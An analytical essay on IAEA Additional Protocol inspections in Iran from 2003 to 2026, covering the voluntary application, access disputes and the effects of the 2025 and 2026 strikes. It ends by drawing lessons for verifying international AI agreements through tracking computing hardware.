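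The opposing view is that the Protocol mainly helps inspectors test leads they already have. To visit a location away from nuclear sites, the Agency needs a question to resolve and must name the specific place. Article 4 also forbids it to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it cannot visit every declared workshop in turn, let alone every large building in a province. The one measure designed for a broad search is wide-area environmental sampling, which the Agency cannot use until the Board approves it. Hirsch wrote in 2004 that the technology was not yet fully developed and that many states might resist it because it was so indiscriminate.

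The Agency's powers are even weaker where there is no sign of nuclear material. The Protocol's definition of fuel-cycle research covers enrichment, reactors and similar work, but not the development of detonators or other non-nuclear parts of a weapon. The Protocol does not expressly rule out visiting a laboratory that tests explosives, but the Agency would have to explain how the laboratory related to the state's declaration. It would then have to start by taking samples meant to detect nuclear material or activities, which would probably show nothing if the laboratory had never handled uranium.

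A government that has read INFCIRC/540 also knows where the Agency's rights are strongest, and can move secret work elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose inspectors with a Protocol would find 70% of secret programmes on declared sites and 20% of those elsewhere. If 100 programmes were split evenly between the two, inspectors would find 45. If states then moved 40 of the programmes off declared sites, inspectors would find only 25.

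The Protocol lets inspectors search declared sites, but everywhere else, including Natanz in 2001, it mostly lets them test leads. If Iran had had a Protocol in force that year, it would have had to include the enrichment plants in its ten-year plans as soon as the responsible authorities approved them. If Iran had left them out, the Agency would still have needed someone to notice the construction and suspect its purpose. The Agency could then have demanded samples on 24 hours' notice, but those samples would probably have been clean until contaminated centrifuge parts arrived. Inspectors would have learned more from their right to look around after sampling, when they could have seen a large, undeclared underground hall.

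## Iran's voluntary use of the Protocol and its end in February 2006

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from late 2003, after the exposure of Natanz, until February 2006. Iran never ratified the Protocol, so inspectors had the rights it provides only as long as the government chose to grant them.

### From the Board's request to the signature

In June 2003 the IAEA Board asked Iran to sign an Additional Protocol promptly and without conditions. Iran offered only to negotiate one, and the Board noted in its resolution of 12 September that this fell short of its request.

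The end-of-October deadline in that resolution applied to Iran's past failures and its cooperation with inspectors. In a separate paragraph, the Board asked Iran to sign, ratify and apply the Protocol, but set no date. By the October deadline, Iran was to grant unrestricted access to whatever locations the Agency considered necessary, which in one respect was more than the Protocol would have required.

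Iran answered ten days before the deadline, when the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany visited Tehran. In their joint statement of 21 October, reprinted as the UK Parliament's *Tehran Declaration* (2003), Iran agreed to sign the Protocol, start ratifying it and cooperate under its terms in the meantime. It also agreed to suspend enrichment and reprocessing voluntarily. The ministers recognised Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy and expected the Board to be able to resolve "the immediate situation" if the Director General confirmed that Iran had fully carried out its decisions. They added that Iran "could expect easier access to modern technology and supplies" once international concerns were fully resolved. Two years later, the two sides disagreed about who had broken the agreement.

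Iran's ambassador delivered a letter accepting the Protocol on 10 November and announced that the suspension began that day, according to the IAEA's *Iran to Sign Additional Protocol and Suspend Uranium Enrichment and Reprocessing* (2003). On 21 November the Board approved Iran's intention to sign, as Dawn's *IAEA okays Iran plan for inspections* reported, and Iran signed on 18 December. Inspectors had already started before the signing, with complementary access at the Isfahan nuclear centre and at Karaj between 8 and 16 December (IAEA, 2004).

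### Acting "as if" the Protocol were in force

Iran's parliament never ratified the Protocol, so it never entered into force. In the November letter Iran undertook to act as if it had, and it did so quite literally. Although no deadline applied without entry into force, Iran treated its first declaration as due on 18 June 2004, six months after the signature. It submitted the declaration on 21 May and described it as early.

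In 2016 Iran began applying the Protocol provisionally under Article 17(b), which was a firmer legal basis than its earlier voluntary use. If Iran had turned inspectors away in 2017, the Agency could have accused it of breaking a commitment under the Protocol. A refusal in 2004 would have broken a promise and probably angered the Board, but the Agency would have found it much harder to call it a breach of the Protocol. In March 2004 the Board urged Iran to ratify the Protocol promptly and recorded how it understood Iran's commitment (IAEA, 2004).

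Many people call both arrangements "provisional application". Iran's delegate used similar language in March 2004, telling the Board that others had asked Iran to apply the Protocol "provisionally pending its ratification" (IAEA, 2004). The later, firmer arrangement lasted longer but ended in much the same way. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that Iran stopped in February 2021 at the direction of its parliament, after almost three years of American sanctions.

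### What inspectors learned from the declarations and visits

Iran updated its declaration in September 2004 and revised parts of it at the IAEA's request after discussions in July, August and October. The IAEA reported in November 2004 that Iran had given access on time since December 2003 and had allowed environmental sampling.

In its reports from November 2004 to February 2006, the Agency counted complementary access visits for separate periods and gave no total. These visits and the two from December 2003 add up to at least 16, if the Agency counted none of them twice.

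| Period | Places | Visits | What the Agency reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 December 2003 | Isfahan nuclear centre, Karaj | 2 | Took place before the signature |
| July and October 2004 | Gchine mine and mill, Saghand mine, Ardakan mill | 3 | Matched Iran's declaration |
| By November 2004 | Lashkar Ab'ad | At least 1 | Monitoring of the dismantled laser plant |
| November 2004 to 1 March 2005 | Three locations, probably including the Isfahan conversion plant and Gchine | 3 | Late reporting of a tunnel at Isfahan |
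| March 2005 | Heavy water plant at Arak | 1 | Plant being prepared for operation |
| September to November 2005 | Not named | 3 | No findings given |
| November 2005 to February 2006 | Not named | 3 | No findings given |

These visits were a small part of the inspectors' work. In a March 2006 note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication datée du 7 mars 2006 reçue de la mission permanente* (2006), Iran counted nearly 1,700 days of inspection in just over three years. Even if each of the 16 visits took several inspectors a couple of days, most of the effort must have gone into ordinary inspections, checks of plant designs and monitoring of the suspension.

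The mines are the clearest example of what the Protocol added. Before applying it, Iran did not have to declare how much uranium its mines could produce. It now reported that Saghand would produce 50 tonnes a year, about five significant quantities, and Gchine 21 tonnes, about two. Inspectors confirmed that Saghand was still under construction and that Gchine had started mining.

Inspectors had more trouble with Gchine's history. A newly founded company with little experience had apparently designed, built and tested part of the mill between 2000 and mid-2001. When Iran showed inspectors the early drawings, someone had blacked out the names, dates and project numbers. Iran said this protected a commercial secret. The Agency also wondered why Iran's atomic energy organisation had left this promising deposit alone from about 1993 to 2000 while it worked on a much poorer one at Saghand. According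 to the reports that Annan forwarded to the Security Council, the Agency had no sign of undeclared mining at Gchine. Inspectors could establish from their visits what was there in 2004 and 2005, but not who had wanted the mill or why.

On 15 December 2004, inspectors used complementary access at the Isfahan conversion plant and found workers already digging a tunnel. Two days earlier, the Agency had received a letter in which Iran described the tunnel as a store for nuclear material. Under the rule Iran had accepted in February 2003, it should have reported the tunnel when it decided to build it, and the Agency recorded the late report as a new failure. Under the old 180-day rule, the report might not have been late. The Protocol was only partly responsible for this finding. The visit showed that digging was under way, but the Agency could have worked out that the report was late from the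 letter, in which Iran wrote that the changes began in September.

Iran also limited the visits in smaller ways. Inspectors could not freely take photographs with their own cameras or bring the pictures back to Vienna, which made it harder for analysts there to check what the inspectors had seen. By August 2005 Iran had agreed to give multiple-entry visas to only 15 of the designated inspectors.

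The Agency's largest open questions were where all the enriched uranium particles had come from and how much work Iran had done on centrifuges, especially a more advanced model called the P-2. Iran said it had received P-2 drawings in the mid-1990s and done nothing with them until 2002. The Agency doubted this because a contractor who had supposedly first seen the drawings in early 2002 modified the design within a short time. Iran replied that it would have made no sense to start on the P-2 before mastering the simpler P-1, and that the Agency had no record that Iran had looked for the special magnets a P-2 needs before 2002. Iran's argument is reasonable, but the absence of known purchases is weak evidence because the programme bought its parts from a secret network.

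The IAEA needed old purchasing records and access to the people who had done the buying, because visits to buildings could not settle the question. The Protocol gave it no general right to either. Iran showed inspectors a one-page offer that the network had made in 1987, but refused to give them a copy. It did the same with a 15-page document that included instructions for casting uranium metal into hemispheres, which the IAEA linked to nuclear weapon components. Iran said the network had supplied this document without being asked, and the IAEA found no indication that anyone had used it.

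Inspectors could still obtain corrections from Iran under the ordinary safeguards agreement, without the Protocol. Iran had maintained that its plutonium experiments ended in 1993, but inspectors analysed plutonium solutions it had already handed over, and the results pointed to a later date. In April 2005 Iran said that it had purified plutonium again in 1995 and 1998, but argued that this did not count as part of the research project.

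### Visits to military sites outside the Protocol

The Agency also asked to see several military sites, and Iran let it in as a "transparency" measure. These visits went beyond what either agreement required. The Agency acknowledged that it had limited legal authority to pursue possible weapons work unless there was some link to nuclear material. It therefore relied on Iran's consent, and Iran could set the terms.

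Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, had housed the Physics Research Centre, which according to Iran prepared for nuclear attacks and accidents and advised the Ministry of Defence. In June 2004 Board members mentioned allegations of nuclear work there. When inspectors arrived at the end of that month, all the buildings were gone. Iran explained that the city of Tehran had won the land back from the ministry and demolished the site over two or three months from December 2003. The documents Iran supplied appeared consistent with this. Inspectors found no nuclear material in soil and plants, but the Agency warned that traces would be very hard to detect after the demolition and that it could no longer verify what work had been done there.

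The centre had also tried to buy equipment that could be useful for enrichment. In January 2006 inspectors sampled some of its vacuum equipment, which Iran presented at a technical university. A month later they met a former head of the centre, a professor at the university, whom Iran had first refused to let them interview. The professor said the equipment was for the university but did not know what research other professors there were doing.

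The Agency was interested in four areas of Parchin, a large military complex. In January 2005, at least two and a half months after the Agency had asked for a visit, Iran let it choose one area and asked it to keep the number of buildings small. Inspectors picked five buildings and moved freely around them. They also asked to see a second area. Iran refused in February but let them in on 1 November. The inspectors saw nothing unusual on either visit, and their samples showed no nuclear material.

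These results provide some evidence, since the Agency had picked the buildings. But Iran had months to prepare, and the samples could not rule out explosives tests that used no uranium. The Agency had received information about alleged high-explosives tests and the design of a missile warhead, and in January 2006 Iran declined to discuss either.

### How the arrangement broke down

Iran had already partly ended its suspension in August 2005, when it restarted the conversion plant at Isfahan. The Board urged Iran to stop again, on the same "voluntary, non-legally binding basis" as before.

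Parliament, which had not ratified the Protocol, now legislated to end its use. Dawn reported that members voted 162 to 42 to speed up a bill that would have stopped voluntary application until other countries recognised Iran's right to fuel-cycle technology. A bill passed on 22 November 2005 required the government to end all voluntary measures only if the case went to the Security Council. Al Bawaba's *Iran* (2005) gives the vote as 114 to 52, with 16 abstentions. RFE/RL's *Iran's Parliament Adopts Tough Nuclear Bill* (2005) reported that the bill still needed approval from the Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian legislation.

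On 3 January 2006 Iran told the Agency that it would resume enrichment research on 9 January. It removed the Agency's seals at Natanz and two other sites on 10 and 11 January, with inspectors present. The Agency had used these seals to monitor the suspension, partly by keeping track of centrifuge parts, and they were unrelated to the Protocol. Without them, the Agency could follow the research effectively only at the pilot plant in Natanz.

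Iran then warned the Board at least twice about the consequences of a referral. On 13 January, its envoy in Vienna said that the new law would end both the suspension and the use of the Protocol, according to Iran Watch's *Soltaniyeh* (2006). Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, sent the Director General a similar message on 2 February, the day the Board met. Larijani (2006) wrote in *IAEA Special Board of Governors Meeting* that the law would leave the government no choice if the Security Council became involved "in any way".

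The Board adopted its resolution on 4 February anyway. The Board called on Iran to suspend enrichment again, reconsider its heavy water reactor, ratify the Protocol promptly and keep applying it until then. It also asked for access to people, purchasing records and certain military workshops. At the Board's request, the Director General reported these requests to the Security Council the same day.

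President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad ordered an end to the use of the Protocol on 5 February, in a letter published in Iran Watch's *Ahmadinejad* (2006). The order cites the new law by its date in the Iranian calendar, which corresponds to 3 December 2005. (The translation gives 3 November, which cannot be right, because parliament had not yet passed the bill.) Iran's letter to the Agency followed on 6 February and had these terms:

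- From that day, Iran would accept inspections only under its safeguards agreement.
- It suspended all voluntary measures, including the Protocol and anything beyond it.
- The Agency was to plan its inspectors' presence on this basis, and by mid-February remove any cameras and seals that went beyond normal safeguards.
- The Agency was to communicate with Iran only through its mission in Vienna.

On 11 February Iran fed UF6 into a single centrifuge at Natanz. The next day the Agency changed its cameras and seals at the Isfahan conversion plant as Iran had requested. It kept those covering the UF6 Iran had produced there and the cylinder-filling stations, because the safeguards agreement still applied to this material. It also kept the enrichment tests at the Natanz pilot plant under surveillance.

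It is hard to say how much parliament's law influenced the decision. The law formally left the government no choice, but nothing in President Ahmadinejad's order suggests that he wanted to keep applying the Protocol. The law also helped Iran's negotiators, because a threat is more credible when the person making it can claim to be unable to withdraw it. Parliament's failure to ratify the Protocol probably mattered more, since it allowed Iran to stop applying it immediately by sending a letter.

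### Iran's case and the Board's

Larijani presented the Protocol and the suspension as voluntary steps that Iran had taken because it trusted the Europeans. He argued that the research Iran resumed in January was peaceful and under the Agency's surveillance, and that nothing had happened in the inspections to justify a report to the Security Council. In Iran's view, the Board was punishing it for ending steps it had never been obliged to take. The Board's resolutions support part of this argument, because they described the suspension as voluntary and not legally binding.

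In its note of March 2006, Iran added that the Agency kept asking for "transparency" without defining it. Iran had opened military sites, let inspectors take more than 30 samples there and arranged interviews, and the Agency still wanted more. The complaint was fair, because a state that does not know what would satisfy inspectors has less reason to keep making concessions.

Other parts of Iran's case are weaker. Larijani claimed that Iran had suspended its activities for more than two and a half years, but the suspension began in November 2003, 26 months before Iran removed the seals. Iran also interrupted the suspension in the summer of 2004, when it resumed making centrifuge parts, and it had assembled 135 new rotors by October. Iran objected to the Agency's use of the word "concealment" and argued that it had reported both the conversion plant and Natanz four years before it had to. That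 is roughly true of the conversion plant, but Iran declared the pilot plant at Natanz only four months before putting uranium into it.

The Europeans had promised easier access to technology once concerns were fully resolved, and by early 2006 the Agency could not say that they were. Several of the open questions were old ones about the P-2 and the network's offers, and Iran was still withholding copies of documents that might have helped answer them. This weakened the objection Iran could make, that the concerns might never be resolved if the Agency kept adding questions.

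The Board based its demands on Iran's record. Iran had hidden nuclear work for two decades in breach of a binding agreement, and the Board considered the voluntary measures the best way to rebuild confidence. That was a good reason to request them, but it did not make them compulsory. Iran was free to stop applying a Protocol it had not ratified, and the Agency was free to withhold assurances it could not support. The legal position changed when the Security Council passed resolutions from 2006 to 2010 that required Iran to ratify the Protocol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Iran did not ratify it.

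The Board's resolution asked Iran to keep applying the Protocol, but it also triggered the law that ended Iran's application of it, and inspectors lost the access it had given them. After Iran's warnings, the Board must have known that this was likely. It may have expected the Security Council to obtain more from Iran than the Agency had, or decided that it could not let Iran use inspectors' access as a bargaining chip.

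### The assessment of February 2006

On 27 February 2006, the IAEA reported that it had accounted for all the nuclear material Iran had declared and had seen no diversion to weapons. But it could not conclude that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The Agency had reached the same two findings in November 2004 and September 2005. It explained that answering the second question takes a long time even with a Protocol in force. It expected to need even longer in Iran because of the hidden programme, the gaps in what it knew about the centrifuges, the document on casting uranium metal and the unclear role of the military.

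Inspectors had gained a better picture of Iran's current mines, plants and laboratories during the two years that Iran applied the Protocol voluntarily. Most of their remaining questions were about the 1980s and 1990s. Three weeks after losing the use of the Protocol, the Agency wrote in the same report that its ability to reconstruct this history would be limited unless Iran also gave it access beyond the Protocol, to people, purchasing records and military workshops.

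## What inspectors could still establish after the Protocol stopped

Iran ended its use of the Additional Protocol by letter in February 2006, but ordinary inspections under the safeguards agreement continued. Inspectors regained their rights under the Protocol in January 2016 and lost them again in February 2021. Since the air strikes of June 2025, they have also been unable to track most of the uranium that Iran had declared.

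| What inspectors could check | Feb 2006 to Jan 2016 | Jan 2016 to Feb 2021 | Feb 2021 to June 2025 | June 2025 to Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium at declared plants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only at undamaged plants, and since March 2026 only at Bushehr |
| Centrifuge workshops | Only from 2014, under an interim deal | Yes | No | No |
| Uranium mines and mills | Only from 2014, with few exceptions | Yes | No | No |
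| Heavy water plant at Arak | Mostly by satellite | Yes | By satellite | By satellite |
| Places Iran had not declared | With Iran's consent | By right, though Iran resisted in 2020 | With Iran's consent | No |

### Ten years of checking declared plants

By November 2007 the Agency could describe the commercial enrichment plant at Natanz in detail. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), Iran had fed about 1,240 kilograms of UF6 since February into 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges, or 2,952 machines. Inspectors had visited unannounced seven times since March. Iran said it had enriched uranium to as much as 4.8%, while the highest level in the Agency's own samples was 4.0%. The conversion plant at Isfahan had produced about 266 tonnes of uranium as UF6, all of it under the Agency's seals and cameras.

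The Agency knew much less about where the centrifuges came from. Iran no longer sent it declarations on centrifuge manufacture, uranium mining or research that did not involve nuclear material. Iran mentioned tests of a new centrifuge model that November, but said it was sharing this voluntarily. At Arak, inspectors could visit the reactor under construction but had no routine access to the heavy water plant, so the Agency relied on satellite images, which suggested the plant was running. The Agency confirmed that Iran had not diverted declared material, but warned that its "knowledge about Iran's current nuclear programme is diminishing".

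In 2011, inspectors were still measuring declared uranium closely. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) reports that the pilot plant had produced 73.7 kilograms of UF6 enriched up to 20% by mid-September 2011. That contained at most about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, or 40% of a significant quantity. But inspectors could track uranium mined in Iran only once it entered a declared plant. They had no regular access to the Bandar Abbas mill or its mine, so in October 2011 they sampled the mill's uranium concentrate after it had reached the conversion plant at Isfahan.

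Iran had announced ten more enrichment plants and claimed to have laser enrichment technology, but gave the Agency no substantive details of either. The Agency could rule out reprocessing only at the places it could visit.

Iran built the enrichment plant at Fordow in this period and disclosed it in September 2009, after foreign intelligence services had found it. The plant was on an existing defence site and was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. Once Iran had declared Fordow, ordinary inspections worked well there. Inspectors counted the centrifuges as workers installed them. In October 2011 they knew that the first two cylinders of uranium had arrived from Natanz, and they had already unsealed one. Before the disclosure, no uranium had gone missing from Natanz, so there was no shortfall to lead inspectors to Fordow.

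The Agency could still learn about the past without the Protocol if Iran chose to help. In August 2007 the two sides agreed on a plan for settling old questions. That autumn Iran handed over copies of the one-page centrifuge offer from 1987 and the 15-page document on casting uranium metal. It had refused to provide copies of either while it was applying the Protocol. The Agency also interviewed officials and members of the supply network. It concluded that Iran's account of its early centrifuge purchases was consistent with other evidence, and it could not confirm an earlier indication that Iran had bought parts for the more advanced P-2 centrifuge.

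Iran was less helpful about possible weapons work, and from August 2008 it stopped engaging substantively with the Agency on the subject. In early 2012 the Agency asked to visit a building at the Parchin military complex where it suspected Iran had tested explosives. Iran did not let Agency representatives in until September 2015, after it had reached a nuclear deal with the major powers. Iranian staff took the samples while the Agency monitored them. By then Iran had altered the site so much that the Agency believed the changes had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

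An interim deal in November 2013 gave inspectors some of the missing access before the Protocol returned. Iran let them see centrifuge workshops, uranium mines and the heavy water plant in exchange for limited relief from sanctions.

### The access dispute of 2020

The full nuclear deal took effect in January 2016. Under it, Iran provisionally applied the Protocol and accepted monitoring that went further, including continuous checks on centrifuge production and uranium concentrate. In the following years, the Agency said repeatedly that it had visited every place in Iran it needed to see.

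The International Atomic Energy Agency then received new leads. In early 2018 Israeli agents removed a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. That September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said publicly that another warehouse, at Turquzabad near the capital, was a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found man-made uranium particles that Iran had not accounted for.

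In 2019 the Agency asked Iran about three more places where it suspected undeclared material or activities, mostly from the early 2000s. It was not satisfied with the answers, and in January 2020 it requested complementary access to two of the places, which it later identified as Varamin and Marivan. It cited Articles 4(b)(i) and 5(c) of the Protocol, which let it take samples at undeclared places on 24 hours' notice.

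Iran refused on 28 January, saying it did not recognise allegations about past activities and had no obligation to respond to them. Iranian officials also objected that the Agency was relying on material from a hostile intelligence service. Their suspicion was understandable, since a forged document could send inspectors to a sensitive site for no good reason. But the Protocol does not restrict which sources the Agency may base its questions on, and taking samples is a fairly modest way to test a doubtful lead.

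On 19 June the Board adopted a resolution, by 25 votes to 2 with 7 abstentions, calling on Iran to cooperate fully and grant prompt access. On 26 August Iran agreed to let inspectors in and described this as voluntary. In return, the Agency stated that, based on the information it then had, it had no further questions or requests for access to undeclared places. Inspectors had visited both locations by the end of September, and samples from each contained man-made uranium particles.

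The Protocol provides for access on 24 hours' notice, but inspectors waited seven months. The Agency had already seen signs in 2019 satellite images that someone was cleaning up part of one location, and the delay left time for more cleanup. The samples still produced evidence about 17 years after some of the suspected work.

Seven months was also much shorter than the three and a half years it took inspectors to get into the building at Parchin. The legal right probably helped, because the Board could point to a specific duty Iran was not meeting. But the comparison is rough, because Parchin was an active military complex, and in 2020 Iran had diplomatic reasons to avoid a worse quarrel, since the United States was trying to restore United Nations sanctions that August.

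Inspectors could not determine from the particles what Iran had done. In a broad assessment in May 2025, the Agency concluded that Varamin, Marivan and a third location had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The dispute led the Board to find Iran in non-compliance the following month. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report that finding to the Security Council (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). It was the first such report in 20 years.

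### What inspectors lost in February 2021

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol and the nuclear deal's extra monitoring. It has sent no updated Protocol declarations since, and inspectors have made no complementary access visits. Cameras in the centrifuge workshops kept recording for a while, but Iran held the recordings, and it removed the cameras in June 2022.

Without a production figure, inspectors could no longer compare the centrifuges Iran had made with those at its declared plants and ask where the rest were. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021) concluded that the restrictions had made it harder for inspectors to detect whether Iran was diverting assets to undeclared facilities.

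Iran also stopped applying the rule that it must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. It has since announced several new reactors without giving the Agency early design information on any of them. The Agency maintains that Iran cannot drop this rule on its own.

Inspectors continued to measure uranium at the declared plants. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, and the Agency had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, or 98%. But the Agency could not have given a reliable figure for the number of centrifuges in the country that day. If Iran had built a small secret plant, inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing that declared uranium had been moved there, but very little chance of noticing that centrifuges had been moved there.

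### After the strikes of June 2025

Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June. The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. The strikes affected seven declared plants that contained nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Iran may have moved some of this material beforehand. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the Agency as the strikes began that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them later.

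The Agency has lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera images that inspectors use to track what is in each store. If inspectors return, they will have to measure everything again, and they may not be able to explain a shortfall. The 440.9 kilograms contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The Agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of this uranium remains at one site. If inspectors found exactly 200 kilograms there and nothing elsewhere, the missing 240.9 kilograms would contain almost six significant quantities of uranium-235. It might lie under rubble, or Iran might have moved it to a hidden store, and the Agency could not determine which from the material balance alone.

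Inspectors regained some access in late August 2025, when they returned to the Bushehr power plant. On 9 September the Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. In October and November inspectors made three visits to Bushehr and seven to undamaged facilities in Tehran. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. Even so, the IAEA reported that by late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into 12 of its 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The exception was a power plant in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material.

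On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the Agency stopped its inspections a second time. It has since inspected only Bushehr, in early June and in September. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum in June on ending the war. Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Inspectors have still not visited the enrichment sites.

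In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the Agency wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes its appeal for "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return. This is much worse than in 2007 or 2011, when the Agency could vouch for the declared uranium and was uncertain only about the rest. The Agency has not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although it aims to detect any diversion of this material within one month.

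In February 2026 Iran wrote to the Agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reports the Iranian ambassador in Vienna's argument that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect. Iran has also argued that the United States could use inspection data to plan further strikes, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

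Two countries have bombed plants that inspectors used to visit, so Iran's worry about targeting is reasonable, and it has good reason to negotiate how visits take place. The Agency accepts that the situation is unprecedented but says Iran cannot make its legal obligations conditional on the removal of threats. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November that no technical reason kept inspectors out, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

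Iran's case is weakest on the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it declared on 12 June 2025. In February 2026 the Agency offered to examine the plant's design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, so that nobody would have to enter a damaged tunnel. By June Iran had still not given it access to the design or the plant. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles coming and going at an entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The Agency knew which entrance to ask about and had a legal right to inspect the material, but could not get in.

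### Would the Protocol have exposed Natanz or Fordow?

Iran was not applying the Protocol when Natanz became public in 2002 or when Fordow did in 2009, so we can only ask what inspectors could have learned if Iran had been applying it. If Iran had brought a Protocol into force at the start of 1998, the year after the model text appeared, inspectors would have had only about four years of declarations before Natanz became public in August 2002.

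The centrifuge programme grew quickly in those years. Iran told the Agency in 2007 that it had begun additional studies at Amir Kabir University around 1998, tested centrifuges successfully at the end of the decade and considered sites at Karaj and Isfahan before choosing Natanz. It bought vacuum equipment, special steel and high-strength aluminium abroad, and had parts made in workshops that mostly belonged to military industrial organisations. To keep all this secret under the Protocol, Iran would have had to submit a false declaration, which a single scientific article or customs record could have contradicted.

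Such contradictions become more likely with time. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of declarations gave the Agency a 10% chance of discovering the centrifuge programme. The chance would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, over four years and about 65% over ten. The real chance might fall from year to year as Iran learned what the Agency checked. Still, under the Protocol the Agency would probably have had a better chance of discovering the long research effort than the plant at Natanz, where construction began only in 2001.

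A Protocol might also have deterred Iran from starting some of the work. The Agency's 2011 report describes a structured programme of weapons-related activities that ran until the end of 2003, when Iran signed the Protocol. But the programme may have stopped because American forces had invaded neighbouring Iraq that March, or because inspectors had spent the year uncovering Iran's laboratories. The Agency also had signs that some of the activities continued afterwards.

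At Fordow, too, Iran may have waited until inspectors lost their right to visit. Iran told the Agency that it decided to build the enrichment plant there in the second half of 2007, but satellite images indicated that construction at the site had resumed in 2006, the year Iran stopped applying the Protocol. However, the images also showed construction between 2002 and 2004, which overlapped with the first months of the Protocol's use. Iran said it wanted a protected site because of threats of military attack, and the later bombing of Natanz makes this motive easy to believe.

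The main argument against the Protocol as a way to find hidden sites is that, in the seven years when Iran applied it, no Protocol declaration is publicly known to have given inspectors their first lead to a secret nuclear site there. The leads to Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan became public or reached the Agency only after Israel had seized the archive, when Iran had already been applying the Protocol for two years. There may have been few active sites left to find, and if the Protocol had deterred new ones, we would expect no such leads. But these three older sites existed, and inspectors had not identified them from the declarations.

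Iran could also have lied in a longer declaration. When it submitted its first declaration under the Protocol in May 2004, it did not tell the Agency about its work at Varamin and Marivan. The Protocol mostly covers current activities, so Iran may not have had to list places where work had ended, but the safeguards agreement had always required it to report any uranium it used there. Iran withheld this for more than 15 years, so it would probably also have left Natanz out of a ten-year plan.

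Even a comparison of centrifuge numbers would have given inspectors little evidence of Fordow. Iran had installed no centrifuges there when inspectors first visited in October 2009, and only 412 of the planned 3,000 two years later. If the Agency had been counting rotor tubes in 2008, it might have found no surplus. Satellite images alone would not have been strong evidence of an enrichment plant either, because tunnelling at a defence site had an obvious military explanation.

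The Protocol would therefore have given the Agency a fair chance of discovering before 2002 that Iran was working on centrifuges, a smaller chance of finding Natanz, and probably very little chance of finding Fordow without intelligence from a government. It would have been more useful once someone had supplied an address, as at the Kalaye workshop. But even a visit to Fordow in 2008 would have been hard to interpret. Samples taken there up to April 2011 showed no enriched uranium, so inspectors would have had to work out the purpose of the halls from their layout, and Iran might not have let them look around.

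## Why checking declared AI computing cannot rule out hidden data centres

A verifier that checked only the AI computing that states and companies report could miss a hidden data centre, just as inspectors who measured Iran's declared uranium missed Fordow.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that inspections without the Additional Protocol repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker attributes this partly to negotiators' assumptions around 1970, including that few states could build a whole fuel cycle alone. Baker recommends that states begin with a limited verification system for AI and give it flexible powers, so that they can close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Flexibility is emphasised because improvements to nuclear safeguards that each state had to ratify took years longer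 than those the Agency's members could adopt by majority vote.

Later papers go into more detail. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses each of 24 Agency tools for possible use on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) turns the Agency's distinction between correctness and completeness into separate checks on computing.

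### Why agreements would track chips

Building an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled engineers, electricity and a great deal of computing power (compute). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons to base verification on compute. Advanced models require it, large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than files, governments can restrict who gets chips, engineers can measure how much work the chips do, and chip production is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Buyers are concentrated too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

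Baker and colleagues compare compute with other things a verifier could track. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, so a state could hide them on a few drives. Electricity is hard to hide, but it has so many other uses that a verifier would have to look into much of the economy. High-end AI chips are bulky and fairly specialised, so a verifier can account for them while intruding less on the rest of the economy.

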